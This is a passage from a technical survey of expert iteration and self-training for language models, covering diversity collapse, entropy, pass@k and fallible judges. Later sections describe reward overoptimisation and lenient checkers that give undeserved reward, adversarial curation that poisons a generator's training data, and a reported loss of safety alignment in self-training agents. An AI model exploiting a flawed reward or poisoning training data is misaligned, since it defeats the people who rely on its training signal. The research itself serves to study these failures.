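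Havrilla and colleagues concluded that neither method explored much. The pass@96 scores levelled off early and were similar across methods, and more detailed rewards hardly helped. They suggested that the models were mainly using what they had learned in pretraining.

Later work changes the ranking of the methods more than it changes this conclusion. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on synthetic problems about filtering, transforming and counting integers. The model solved 67.3% of test problems before training, 66.9% after one round of filtered fine-tuning, 70.1% after three rounds, and 77.8% after GRPO. Chaudhry tried nine settings for one-round filtered fine-tuning and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. However, GRPO drew fresh samples 300 times and the three-round version only three times, so this comparison doesn't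 isolate the effect of learning from wrong answers.

The GRPO models were more reliable, but with 64 attempts per problem they solved between 95.7% and 96.7% of a subset of 100 problems, while the starting model solved 98.0%.

### Diversity and transfer over repeated rounds

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) tracked diversity from round to round. The researchers first trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on human solutions. In each later round, the current model wrote 50 answers per problem and trained on the correct ones. They compared this with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of correct and wrong answers, and with alternating between the two methods.

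Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8% to 68.9% with filtered fine-tuning, to 71.0% with DPO and to 72.8% with the alternating method. Across models and tasks, gains usually levelled off or reversed slightly after four or five rounds.

Mistral's outputs became less varied by three measures: the number of distinct word sequences, the difference in meaning between answers, and the share of distinct equations. This happened with all three methods, in both correct and wrong answers. Wu, Li and Liu also retested the first-round model on problems that the trained model solved but the first-round model had failed with its most likely answer. Given up to 64 attempts, the first-round model solved nearly all of them, so the later rounds had mostly made it easier to find solutions the model could already produce.

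A further experiment tested transfer by training on GSM8K and measuring accuracy on algebra problems from MATH. Filtered fine-tuning and the alternating method made the model worse at these problems. DPO improved overall accuracy but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest of the five difficulty levels.

Wu, Li and Liu suggest that the loss of diversity may cause the poor transfer. But diversity also fell in their DPO experiment, where overall transfer improved. Repeated training on simple word problems could also damage algebra performance directly, through ordinary forgetting. They sampled at a temperature of 0.75 and cut off the least likely tokens, which would have made the outputs less diverse even without a filter. So the experiment shows that accuracy can rise while diversity falls, but not how much of the fall was due to training on successes.

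Diversity doesn't fall by every measure in every loop. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write small programs that transform text, and used an exact interpreter to check them. Over two further rounds of STaR, pass@8 rose by 6.4 and then 2.3 percentage points on an easier test set, and by 3.2 and then 3.9 points on a harder one. The number of distinct solutions in the training data also rose. Yet in all four training runs, the original model solved more problems than the trained one when both had 64 attempts.

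### Loops that kept improving

Expert iteration in Hex improved in every round, but it used a tree search that also tries moves the apprentice would rarely choose, a source of new attempts that filtered sampling lacks.

Li and colleagues' theorem prover, OptProver, is closer to the language-model case. Its pass@32 rose along with its pass@1, though new problems contributed to the gains. This result rules out the claim that expert iteration must lower pass@k at every k.

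*HexIt* (2026) separates new solutions from extra training. Its model learns to divide solid shapes into six-sided blocks, a task from engineering simulation. On the largest shapes with bevelled edges, expert iteration raised the average best score in 20 attempts from 0.203 to 0.355. Of these 193 shapes, the number that the model never solved in 60 attempts fell from 133 to an average of 103.5.

In a control run, the model kept training on the first round's solutions without searching for more. It received as many updates as the full run but didn't improve on the validation set. The full run's gains therefore came from newly found solutions, and they continued even though the search solved fewer new shapes in each round.

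### Whether low entropy causes the stall

*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (Shen, 2026) tested whether low entropy by itself stops progress. If it does, a model that starts with low entropy should finish behind one that starts with more. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and solves geometry problems. The first stage of training used a larger teacher in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, the model copied the teacher's correct solutions. In on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own responses and learned to match the teacher's token probabilities at each position. In every case, the model was then trained with GRPO.

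| First stage | Entropy during GRPO | pass@16 before GRPO | pass@16 after GRPO | Best validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 0.067–0.16 | 74.4% | 73.4% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning with a task instruction | 0.015–0.04 | 69.2% | 72.4% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning without it | 0.015–0.04 | 72.4% | 73.5% | 53.1% |

The first stage had a large and lasting effect on entropy but little effect on the outcome. The early advantage in pass@16 had disappeared by the end of GRPO. Havrilla and colleagues found something similar in 2024. PPO added seven points to their more varied two-pass model and three to the four-pass model, but the two finished close together, at 43% and 44%.

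Shen claims only an association. Distillation used all 2,101 training problems, while fine-tuning used only the 807 that the teacher had solved. Shen did not repeat the training runs with different seeds. Other methods reach similar scores on this benchmark, so a better starting model may have had little room to improve the final score. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, which may help a narrow model recover diversity. A model trained in a loop that uses only successes might not recover as well.

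Other experiments also count against entropy as the cause. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) compared a version of GRPO that emphasises wrong answers with one that directly rewards entropy. Their entropies were nearly equal, at 0.742 and 0.758, but the version with the entropy reward did worse than ordinary GRPO at every k from 1 to 256. Much of its extra entropy went into repetitive or low-quality text.

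In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with random rewards. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in either case. A 7-billion-parameter model barely improved when trained on harder problems. They conclude that entropy doesn't determine performance, although training with random rewards is very unusual.

Together with the clipping test, these results suggest that low entropy is a warning sign, and that raising entropy helps only if the model produces useful new attempts.

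### Measures that disagree

Average token entropy is easy to record, but it doesn't distinguish a choice between two synonyms from a choice between two methods of proof. Suppose a model writes 200-token solutions and assigns probability 1 to every token except one, where it picks algebra or geometry with equal probability. Its average entropy is 0.69/200, or about 0.003. A second model that always uses algebra but makes 20 even choices between two synonyms in a solution of the same length has 20 times the average entropy.

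This may be why entropy often fails to predict accuracy. In a set of training runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that the runs' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by performance.

*Answer entropy* is calculated after grouping responses by their final answer, so differences in wording don't affect it. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measured it over 256 responses per question and found that it fell after reinforcement learning at every level of difficulty, even on questions the starting model almost never solved. On those questions, the trained model often settled on a wrong answer. However, answer entropy can't distinguish between different methods that lead to the same correct answer.

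Counting distinct solutions can show whether a method loses diversity, but the result depends on what counts as distinct. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) trained one model to explore and a second to imitate the first model's shortest correct solutions. Over several rounds, the second model's solutions generally became more accurate and more varied in meaning, while their wording became less varied. Preserving varied wording may not prevent a loss of accuracy. In *No Model Required* (2026), a filter kept text diverse over six generations of fine-tuning, but accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning still fell from 72.9% to about 65%, much as it did without the filter.

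Once "distinct" is defined, diversity can still be measured in two ways. *Richness* is the number of different items, and *evenness* is how equally the model uses them. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own unfiltered text and compared samples of 13,000 words. After nine generations, the text had 24% fewer distinct words. But its *collision entropy*, −log₂ Σp², had risen by 0.91 bits, which means that the chance that two randomly chosen words would match had almost halved. The model had lost rare words, but it also relied less on the most common ones.

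The same could happen to solutions. Suppose a model uses one method with probability 0.91 and each of nine others with probability 0.01. After training, it uses two of them equally often.

| | Distinct methods | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 0.17 |
| After | 2 | 0.50 |

By the second measure, diversity has nearly tripled. But if a harder problem needs one of the eight lost methods, the model can no longer solve it. Srivastava's experiment had no checker and counted words, so it doesn't show how often this happens in expert iteration.

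The most relevant measure of whether the loop can continue is pass@k on problems the model has not yet mastered, with k equal to the number of samples the next round will draw per problem and the same sampling temperature as in training. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.01, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 samples, but only a 4% chance in four. A loop that draws four samples per problem can therefore stall while pass@256 is still high. The number of newly solved problems in each round, which *HexIt* recorded, measures the same thing after the round ends. Counts of distinct correct solutions can give an earlier warning, because a model may lose most of its methods for a problem before it stops solving it.

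## Methods that keep the loop exploring

Drawing more samples makes rare solutions easier to find, but the computation required rises quickly. A solution with probability 0.001 needs about 700 samples for an even chance of appearing once. AlphaGo Zero finds neglected moves by adding noise at the root of each search, but a language model has no short list of moves to add noise to. Researchers have instead changed how the loop collects data, how it retrains the model and which outputs the training favours.

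### Choosing an approach before solving

Independent samples often repeat the same method in different words. Gurung and colleagues counter this by having the model choose an approach before it writes a solution.

1. In one planning call, the model proposes several approaches to a problem. In a version called Verbalized Sampling, it lists them with an estimated probability for each. In another, GROOT, it draws a tree of the decisions involved, such as which algorithm to use, and picks distinct paths through the tree.
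2. In separate calls, the model receives the problem with one of the approaches and writes a solution as if it had thought of that approach itself.
3. The algorithm discards responses that mention the instruction and programs that fail the tests.
4. The model trains on the rest, with only the original problem as the prompt.

Ordinary filtering doesn't make rare approaches more common. Suppose a model uses approach A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. Four independent samples include C only 4% of the time, whereas a plan that lists all three approaches ensures that C is tried.

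The training set consisted of 1,833 programming problems that the 4-billion-parameter model rarely solved. With four attempts per problem, GROOT solved 155 of them, compared with 42 for independent sampling. The table shows the trained models' results on equally hard problems, averaged over two other benchmarks.

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
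| Correct, 64 independent samples per problem | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Correct, 4 GROOT samples | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| Correct, 4 Verbalized Sampling samples | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Incorrect, 4 GROOT samples | 1.1% | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Incorrect, 4 Verbalized Sampling samples | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

The number of solved training problems doesn't explain the gains. With 64 independent samples at a temperature of 1.5, the model solved 379 training problems, more than twice as many as GROOT, but training on those solutions raised pass@8 only to 2.1%.

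More surprisingly, incorrect programs that followed varied approaches were better training data than correct independent ones. Gurung and colleagues conclude that diversity can matter more than correctness, perhaps because a program with a bug can still use a sensible algorithm. The amount of data may also have contributed. GROOT solved only 155 problems, so with four attempts at each of 1,833 problems, at most 620 of its roughly 7,300 responses can be correct. The incorrect set could therefore have been ten times as large as the correct one.

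A second task, planning the next passage of a story, gives a fairer comparison because the training sets were the same size. A plan counted as a success if it made the real passage easier for the model to predict, cutting perplexity by at least 10%. With eight plans per passage, the model trained on GROOT's *worst* plans succeeded on 7.5% of passages, compared with 6.8% for the model trained on good independent plans and 10.6% for the one trained on good GROOT plans. Training on varied plans that failed still worked slightly better than training on similar plans that succeeded, and filtering for quality helped in both tasks.

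Training on the varied data also worked better than training on samples from a much larger teacher. In a comparison that allowed longer responses, independent samples from a 235-billion-parameter model gave a pass@64 of 13.4%, while the small model's own varied solutions gave 20.1% with GROOT and 22.8% with Verbalized Sampling. After reinforcement learning, the GROOT model reached 18.0%, compared with 10.9% for the model first trained on four independent samples per problem. With a second 4-billion-parameter model, however, reinforcement learning led to similar final scores from every starting point, and the varied data only sped up progress.

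The sample counts leave out the planning call, so four samples take five calls. The extra call is minor compared with the independent baseline's 64 samples. A more serious limit is that the experiments used only small models, two kinds of task and one round of self-training.

### Training a model not to repeat itself

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, get varied solutions without a separate plan. The model solves each problem five times in a row. Each prompt after the first includes all the earlier solutions and asks for a different approach. The model then trains on all five as if it had written each from the problem alone.

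In the example with approaches A, B and C, suppose the model is told to write two solutions that use different approaches, and always does so. On average, the training data are then 50% A, 45% B and 5% C, so imitating them makes the model five times as likely to use C. In practice, the model sometimes repeats an approach despite the instruction, and its later solutions are correct less often.

Fithian and colleagues tested this on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and a set of data-science tasks, DS-1000.

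| Benchmark | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@100 before | pass@100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 63.2% |

Training on the same number of independent solutions changed pass@100 by only 0.7, 1.8 and −3.4 points. Training a model on its own unfiltered outputs should change it little. The model trained on varied solutions solved 244 of the 600 problems that the original had failed in 200 attempts, and failed 37 that the original had solved. Its correct programs also differed more in structure, not just in variable names.

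The method uses no checker, but adding one helped. Fithian and colleagues trained on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half. Keeping only correct solutions for training raised pass@1 by 1.1 to 2.0 points. It also raised pass@100 by 3.2 points on DS-1000, but made no clear difference to pass@100 on the other two benchmarks. Most of the coverage therefore came from the instruction to differ, while the checker recovered some first-try accuracy.

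Writing solutions in sequence helps only models whose solutions otherwise vary little. Across nine models on HumanEval+, the six whose programs varied least gained between 2.8 and 21.5 points of pass@100, while some of the more varied models lost coverage. The method also takes more compute than sampling in parallel, because each prompt contains all the earlier solutions. Fithian and colleagues tested it only on programming and for a single round, and they note that this doesn't show whether it stays stable when repeated.

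### Giving hard problems more samples

A different remedy addresses the tilt towards easy problems. Yao and colleagues' method for dividing a fixed number of samples among problems comes from minimising the noise in the training gradient. If problem i has acceptance rate pᵢ, receives nᵢ samples and has accepted solutions with typical gradient size Gᵢ, its contribution to the noise is at most

Gᵢ² / (pᵢ·nᵢ).

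Minimising the total for a fixed number of samples makes nᵢ proportional to Gᵢ/√pᵢ. In the earlier example, the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, and each problem gets 32 samples. If their gradients are equally large, the formula gives the easy problem 12 samples and the hard one 52. The chance of solving the hard problem at least once then rises from 81% to 93%.

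Taken literally, the formula would assign nearly all samples to problems that the model can't solve or whose answer key is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore add a term that reduces the number of samples towards zero as p approaches zero. The method helps with hard problems that the model sometimes solves, but not with those it can't solve.

Adding the allocation rule to RAFT++ raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4% to 39.6%, but a 7-billion-parameter model's only from 49.06% to 49.13%. The larger model did learn faster with the rule. The method also has to draw pilot samples to estimate each acceptance rate. These accuracies are for single attempts, so they don't show whether the models kept more varied solutions.

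In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) also change the training problems. Their theorem prover learns by expert iteration followed by reinforcement learning, and the second stage uses only problems that the model solves sometimes but no more than 75% of the time. When a proof attempt fails, the system turns the unfinished subgoals into new, simpler theorems. A separate language model also writes easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. These methods supply new problems near the limit of the prover's ability, but they require translating and checking each new statement.

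### Pooling data from earlier rounds

Pooling protects solutions that would otherwise disappear from a small sample by chance. In the earlier calculation, a model refitted to M accepted samples loses 1/M of its expected diversity per round. If each round instead adds M samples to a growing pool and the model fits the whole pool, round n removes only 1/(M·n²) of that diversity. The new samples make up 1/n of the pool, so chance variation in them matters less each round.

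| Accepted samples per round | Diversity left after ten rounds, new data only | Diversity left after ten rounds, pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 6% | 65% |
| 10 | 35% | 85% |

Most of the remaining loss occurs in the first round, so pooling can't help if that round keeps only one solution. *Goedel-Prover* (2025), the predecessor of Lin and colleagues' system, pools correct proofs across rounds but keeps only one randomly chosen proof per theorem, so it relies on having many theorems to preserve different techniques.

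The effect is weaker in experiments than in this idealised calculation. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for up to six rounds on pairs of correct and wrong answers. With 50 samples per question, pooling raised the variety of wording in correct answers from 0.309 to 0.348 on GSM8K and from 0.612 to 0.635 on MATH. With ten samples, it made almost no difference on GSM8K and slightly reduced variety on MATH.

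Pooling worked better when the algorithm also chose varied examples from the pool. Qin and colleagues first removed outliers, which were often poor answers, and then repeatedly added whichever response made the selected set most varied. With 50 samples per question, this made the model's answers more varied, raising the GSM8K figure to 0.448. However, the share of questions solved within 50 attempts didn't improve, going from 97.5% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 60.6% to 58.6% on MATH.

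### Restarts and KL penalties

Restarting each round from the original model protects general abilities better than it protects rare solutions, and it may also slow learning. *Echo Chamber* (2025) ran three rounds of expert iteration on a model of 150 million parameters that had learned several solution formats during pretraining, restarting from the pretrained model each round. The model shifted towards one dominant format more slowly than with PPO, and the paper suggests the restarts were the reason. But expert iteration was also consistently less accurate than PPO. Because the comparison changed the whole algorithm, it doesn't isolate the effect of restarting.

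A KL penalty also keeps the model near its starting point. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek et al., 2025) analyses a simple problem with several equally good actions and one bad one. Without the penalty, REINFORCE and GRPO eventually settle on a single good action, because each chance success makes that action more likely to be chosen again. REINFORCE with the penalty keeps all the good actions in their original proportions, so it preserves their initial variety but can't increase it.

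The penalty also limits how much training can increase rare successes. With 0/1 rewards and a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of success by e^(1/β), which is about 148 at β = 0.2. A problem with a starting success rate of 1% can then reach at most 60%, and one that starts at 0.01% can reach only 1.5%. Petrenko and colleagues cite several studies in which KL penalties limited learning, and Lin and colleagues dropped the penalty to encourage exploration. Mixing in reference data also gives up some improvement for stability.

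### Averaging the weights of two checkpoints

An early checkpoint from a long fine-tuning run usually gives more varied but less accurate answers than a late one. Dang and colleagues combined the two by averaging their weights. In tests on models with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters, the averaged model recovered nearly all the pass@k lost during fine-tuning and had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint.

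They explain the result by looking at how failure rates differ between problems. For two attempts, the relationship is exact:

pass@2 = 1 − (average failure rate)² − variance of the failure rates.

Average pass@2 equals 1 minus the square of the mean failure rate, minus the variance of the failure rate across problems. The varied policy from the introduction to pass@k fails 70% of the time on each of the two problems, so its pass@2 is 1 − 0.49 − 0 = 0.51. The narrow policy always solves one problem and never solves the other, so its pass@2 is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.50. Raising the sampling temperature lowers the variance but raises the mean failure rate, whereas weight averaging lowered both the variance and the mean failure rate.

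The averaged model was also a better starting point for further training. GRPO reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from either the final checkpoint or an early one with high pass@4. Expert iteration needs a model like this, which produces many correct samples and still covers a wide range of problems.

Other work supports the basic result. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) averaged the weights of two checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model, one taken after three passes through the data and the other after ten. The averaged model had the best pass@1 of any checkpoint and a strong pass@10. Lin and colleagues added averaging to an expert iteration system after they saw pass@1 rise and pass@32 fall late in training. They averaged the fine-tuned model with the base model, started reinforcement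 learning from the result, and averaged again at the end. They report that this raised pass@k for large k.

Averaging takes almost no extra work, because it needs only a saved checkpoint and a choice of how much weight to give it. But most of the careful measurements come from fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, so they don't show how well averaging works over many rounds of self-training.

### Updates that preserve entropy

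Learning from wrong answers is not always enough to keep entropy up. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy. Their remedy, REPO, changes the advantage A of each token:

A′ = A − β·(log π(a|s) − average log π).

The average is over the policy's own choices in that state. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, with β = 0.1. If both appear in correct responses with A = 1, the common token's advantage becomes 0.98 and the rare one's becomes 1.20. If both appear in wrong responses with A = −1, the advantages become −1.02 and −0.80. Training therefore reinforces rare tokens more than common ones when responses are correct and penalizes them less when responses are wrong.

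A fixed β could push entropy too high, so REPO adjusts it during training. It doubles the strength of the correction when entropy is below its starting level, halves it when entropy is above that level, and can reverse the correction's sign. A second method, ADAPO, moves the upper clipping limit between 20% and 32%. Neither method needs an additional checker, and REPO uses only probabilities that training already computes.

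Petrenko and colleagues tested these methods on AIME problems and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model uses software tools to complete tasks. Both methods kept entropy steady and scored higher than the algorithms they modified, which were GRPO and its variant DAPO, which has a looser upper clipping limit. The benefit was larger on AppWorld, perhaps because the model had already trained extensively on problems like AIME's.

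The clearest benefit appeared when the same model was trained on one task and then the other. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly on the second task, while those first trained with DAPO and REPO kept exploring. This result, averaged over three runs, held for both task orders. A low-entropy model may therefore score well on its current task and still be a poor starting point for the next.

However, the best overall result came without an entropy correction, from RLOO. This version of REINFORCE compares each response with the others for the same problem and uses each batch for one update. With more precise arithmetic, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 79% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. Using fresh samples for every update avoids much of the entropy loss that repeated updates cause, but sampling and training then have to wait for each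 other. Expert iteration with long rounds avoids that wait by reusing its samples, so an explicit correction is more useful there.

In theorem proving, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) applies the same idea to whole proofs. It adds extra reward for correct proofs to which the model assigns low probability, and the proofs sampled during training became significantly more varied. Filtered fine-tuning could similarly give more weight to rare accepted solutions. The model would still have to sample those solutions first, so entropy-preserving updates work best alongside methods that find new approaches.

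### Several models and text-level filters

Research on model collapse offers two further remedies, both tested without a correctness checker. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each of ten rounds, the models trained on their shares and wrote new text, which the researchers then pooled, shuffled and divided among the models again.

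A single model predicted real text best at first because it had the most training data. But it deteriorated quickly, and four models performed best on average over ten rounds. Sixteen models started much worse but improved over the rounds. Using several models still helped when real text made up 10% of each round's data, and the advantage was greater with larger models.

Hodel and West suggest that dissimilar models can correct each other's errors. In expert iteration, an exact checker already removes wrong answers, so any further benefit would have to come from models that prefer different correct methods. Their experiment didn't test this because it measured only how well the models predicted text. Splitting the data among several models would also leave each one with fewer solutions to learn from.

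The filter in *No Model Required* selects varied text without using a model. At each position in a document, it measures the length of the shortest string starting there that hasn't appeared earlier in the document. These strings are longer in repetitive text, so the filter keeps the half of the documents with the shortest average length. After six rounds, the model's text had 42% more distinct three-word sequences, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition than text from an unfiltered run.

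A filter based on the model's own token probabilities did not significantly improve these three measures. After one round of training, nearly all documents had similar scores, so the filter's selections were almost random. The text-based filter avoids this problem and takes under 10 milliseconds per document, but it had no effect on accuracy in tests of school mathematics or general knowledge. It measures repetition only within a document, so it would not detect the repetition if a model wrote a thousand fluent proofs that all used the same method.

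## Expert iteration when success cannot be checked exactly

Varied attempts help the loop only if the checker can pick out the good ones. A proof checker can do this for proofs, but essays, advice and pictures have no comparable checker. They have to be checked by a *judge* that can be wrong, usually a person or a reward model trained on people's preferences. Filtered fine-tuning trains the model to imitate whatever the judge accepts, including bad attempts accepted by mistake.

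### Errors that the judge accepts

Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are right, and that a judge accepts all of these plus another 5% that are wrong. It rejects the remaining 85%. One exact round of filtering divides the probability of each accepted output by 0.15, which raises accuracy from 10% to 67% even though the judge makes mistakes. The other third of the new model's outputs are errors that the judge accepts. Since the judge now accepts every output, it measures the model's success rate as 100%, and filtering with it again changes nothing.

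The outcome depends on whether the judge repeats its mistakes. In this example, the same 5 of every 90 wrong outputs (5.6%) always pass. If each wrong output instead had a 5.6% chance of passing every time it appeared, the first round would give the same result, but the second would raise accuracy to 97% and the third to 99.8%.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random mistakes of this kind for GRPO. The result depends on J, the share of right outputs the judge accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Accuracy rises towards 1 if J is positive, falls towards 0 if J is negative, and drifts if J is 0. In the example, J stays at 0.94 in every round when the mistakes are random. When they are fixed, J drops from 0.94 to 0 after one round, because the only wrong outputs left are ones the judge accepts.

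*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested real checkers that were too lenient but still had a positive J. During training, the share of accepted errors fell in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two. This is what we would expect if the checkers' mistakes stayed the same, although the experiment might have missed a slow decline. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs, which were concentrated in tasks that could have been predicted in advance.

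A judge that scores outputs can do more damage than one that only accepts or rejects them. For example, it might give correct outputs a score of 1, certain errors 1.1 and everything else 0. Each round might then multiply an output's probability by e^score before rescaling, as in Ferbach and colleagues' analysis of graded rewards.

| Rounds | Right | Favoured errors | Other errors | Judge's average score |
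|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.16 |
| 5 | 53% | 44% | 3% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 1.06 |
| 30 | 9% | 91% | 0% | 1.09 |

Accuracy peaks at around the fifth round and then falls, but the judge's average score keeps rising, so the decline can't be detected from the score alone.

### Convergence to the judge's opinion

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for linear regression. The model estimates unknown coefficients, and the judge has its own, possibly biased, estimate of them. In each round the model generates data, the judge accepts the points close enough to its own predictions, and the model refits to those points. On average, the distance between the two estimates shrinks by a constant factor per round, apart from sampling noise that vanishes if the datasets keep growing. The model's estimate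 therefore approaches the judge's, even if the judge's is wrong. A stricter judge speeds this up but doesn't change the final estimate.

For example, suppose the true value is 5, the judge's estimate is 5.5, and each round halves the model's distance from the judge's estimate. A model that starts at 8 moves to 6.75, 6.13 and 5.81, and its error falls from 3 toward 0.5. A model that starts at 4 moves to 4.75, 5.13 and 5.31. Its error falls from 1 to 0.13 in two rounds, then grows toward 0.5. A model that starts at 5.1 is already more accurate than the judge, so training increases its error from 0.1 toward 0.5.

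In an experiment with handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues began with an image generator trained on only 500 real pictures. In each of 40 rounds, the judge kept the 10% of generated pictures that it rated most realistic. They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better. With a judge trained on 60,000 real pictures, the best generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker judges, image quality plateaued early or even declined. So the loop can pass information from a well-trained judge to the generator, but it doesn't create that information.

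### Biased and malicious selection

A judge may also have biases unrelated to quality. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, the generator trained on pictures selected by a classifier's confidence. Confidence may partly reflect how clear a picture is, but the classifier was also more confident about some classes than others, so the classes became unequal. When the reward was instead the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

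Even a tiny bias in selection can become important when it is repeated over many rounds. For example, two classes of output might start out equally common, with selection multiplying the odds of one by 1.05 each round. That class would grow from 50% to 51% of the output after one round, which is easy to miss, and to 92% after 50 rounds.

Some people may also choose bad outputs on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick unpopular pictures on a rival's website, knowing the rival will train on the picks. They prove that the honest users' average reward still rises if the attackers' preferences are positively correlated with the honest users'. If the correlation is negative, this is no longer guaranteed, though the attack may still fail.

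A simple case of their model shows why. Suppose honest users give a good output a reward of 1 and a bad one 0, and attackers do the reverse. Once the bad output is rare, honest selection multiplies its probability by about 0.37 per round, and the attackers' selection multiplies it by about 2.72. If attackers make 20% of the choices, the weighted average of these factors is 0.84 and the bad output dies out. If they make 30%, the average is 1.07, so the bad output never disappears.

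Wei and Zhang tested attacks on CIFAR-10, with simulated users who liked airplanes best and cars second best. When attackers reversed a random 20% of preferences between pairs of pictures, the generator still made a reasonable number of airplanes and cars. When the attackers chose which 20% to reverse, the generator made mostly the least popular classes. Picture quality hardly changed, so a quality check would not have revealed the attack. Mixing in real pictures, which had kept the classes balanced in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment, moved the output back towards the real mix of classes but not towards what users wanted. The attack assumes that the attackers know roughly how many of their choices will enter the training data.

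### Retraining the judge

A reward model learns from people's judgements of outputs from an earlier version of the model being trained. As training continues, the model produces outputs unlike those earlier ones, and the reward model gives some of them high scores they don't deserve. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. DAgger solves a similar problem by asking the expert what to do in the states the learner now reaches. The equivalent here is to ask people to judge the model's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on their answers.

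Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers, which let them measure the "true" reward. The policy had 410 million parameters and the judges 70 or 160 million. After one round, the true reward fell below zero when the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance.

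Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each judge on the preferences from all rounds, much as DAgger pools its data. The gains still shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every design they tried. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round became overoptimised early and never recovered, partly because their entropy had fallen. The experiments used PPO, so the figures may differ for filtered fine-tuning. The simulated labeller was also correct by definition, whereas new labels from real people would contain the mistakes that people tend to repeat.

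### Models that judge themselves

Without an outside judge, a model can accept the answer its own samples give most often. This works if its most common answer is usually right. But suppose that on one question it gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. With enough samples, the vote always picks the wrong answer, and one round of training the model to imitate the vote exactly takes its accuracy on that question from 35% to zero.

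Experiments in which models learn from their own answers have had mixed results. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small model that reads images and text became less accurate when it trained on the consensus of seven of its own answers, possibly because the answers were too similar to expose its mistakes. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds, even as it moved on to harder problems.

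Too much training per round may explain some of the failures. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a model that labels speech recordings and trains on its own labels. With 50 passes through the data per round, its F1 score, a measure of labelling accuracy, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 in one test. Ten passes per round gave stable results. Shorter rounds leave the model less time to fit its own mistakes before it relabels the data.

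Other work changes the judge or the reward. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a reward model on its own judgements, combining those from the current round with those from earlier rounds so that no single round has too much influence. This should reduce occasional mistakes, but not those the model makes in every round. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) found that repeated voting makes alternative correct solutions harder to recover, and preserved more of them by also rewarding novelty.

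A closed loop can reduce safety as well as accuracy. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a finding that an isolated group of self-training agents gradually lost its safety alignment, the safe behaviour it had learned in earlier training.

### Training a model to admit that it doesn't know

Even filtering by an exact answer key can fail to reward honesty, because it rejects "I don't know" along with wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the answers that remain teaches a model to guess. *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, while the reward for declining to answer rises with the number of reasoning steps the model writes first. If the model's attempts initially average 10 steps with a standard deviation of 2, declining after 6 steps earns −0.9, after 10 steps 0,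 and after 14 steps 0.9.

1. The method starts from a model that has learned to express doubt after answers like those it used to get wrong.
2. The model writes several responses to each question, and the algorithm resamples them to favour those with high rewards.
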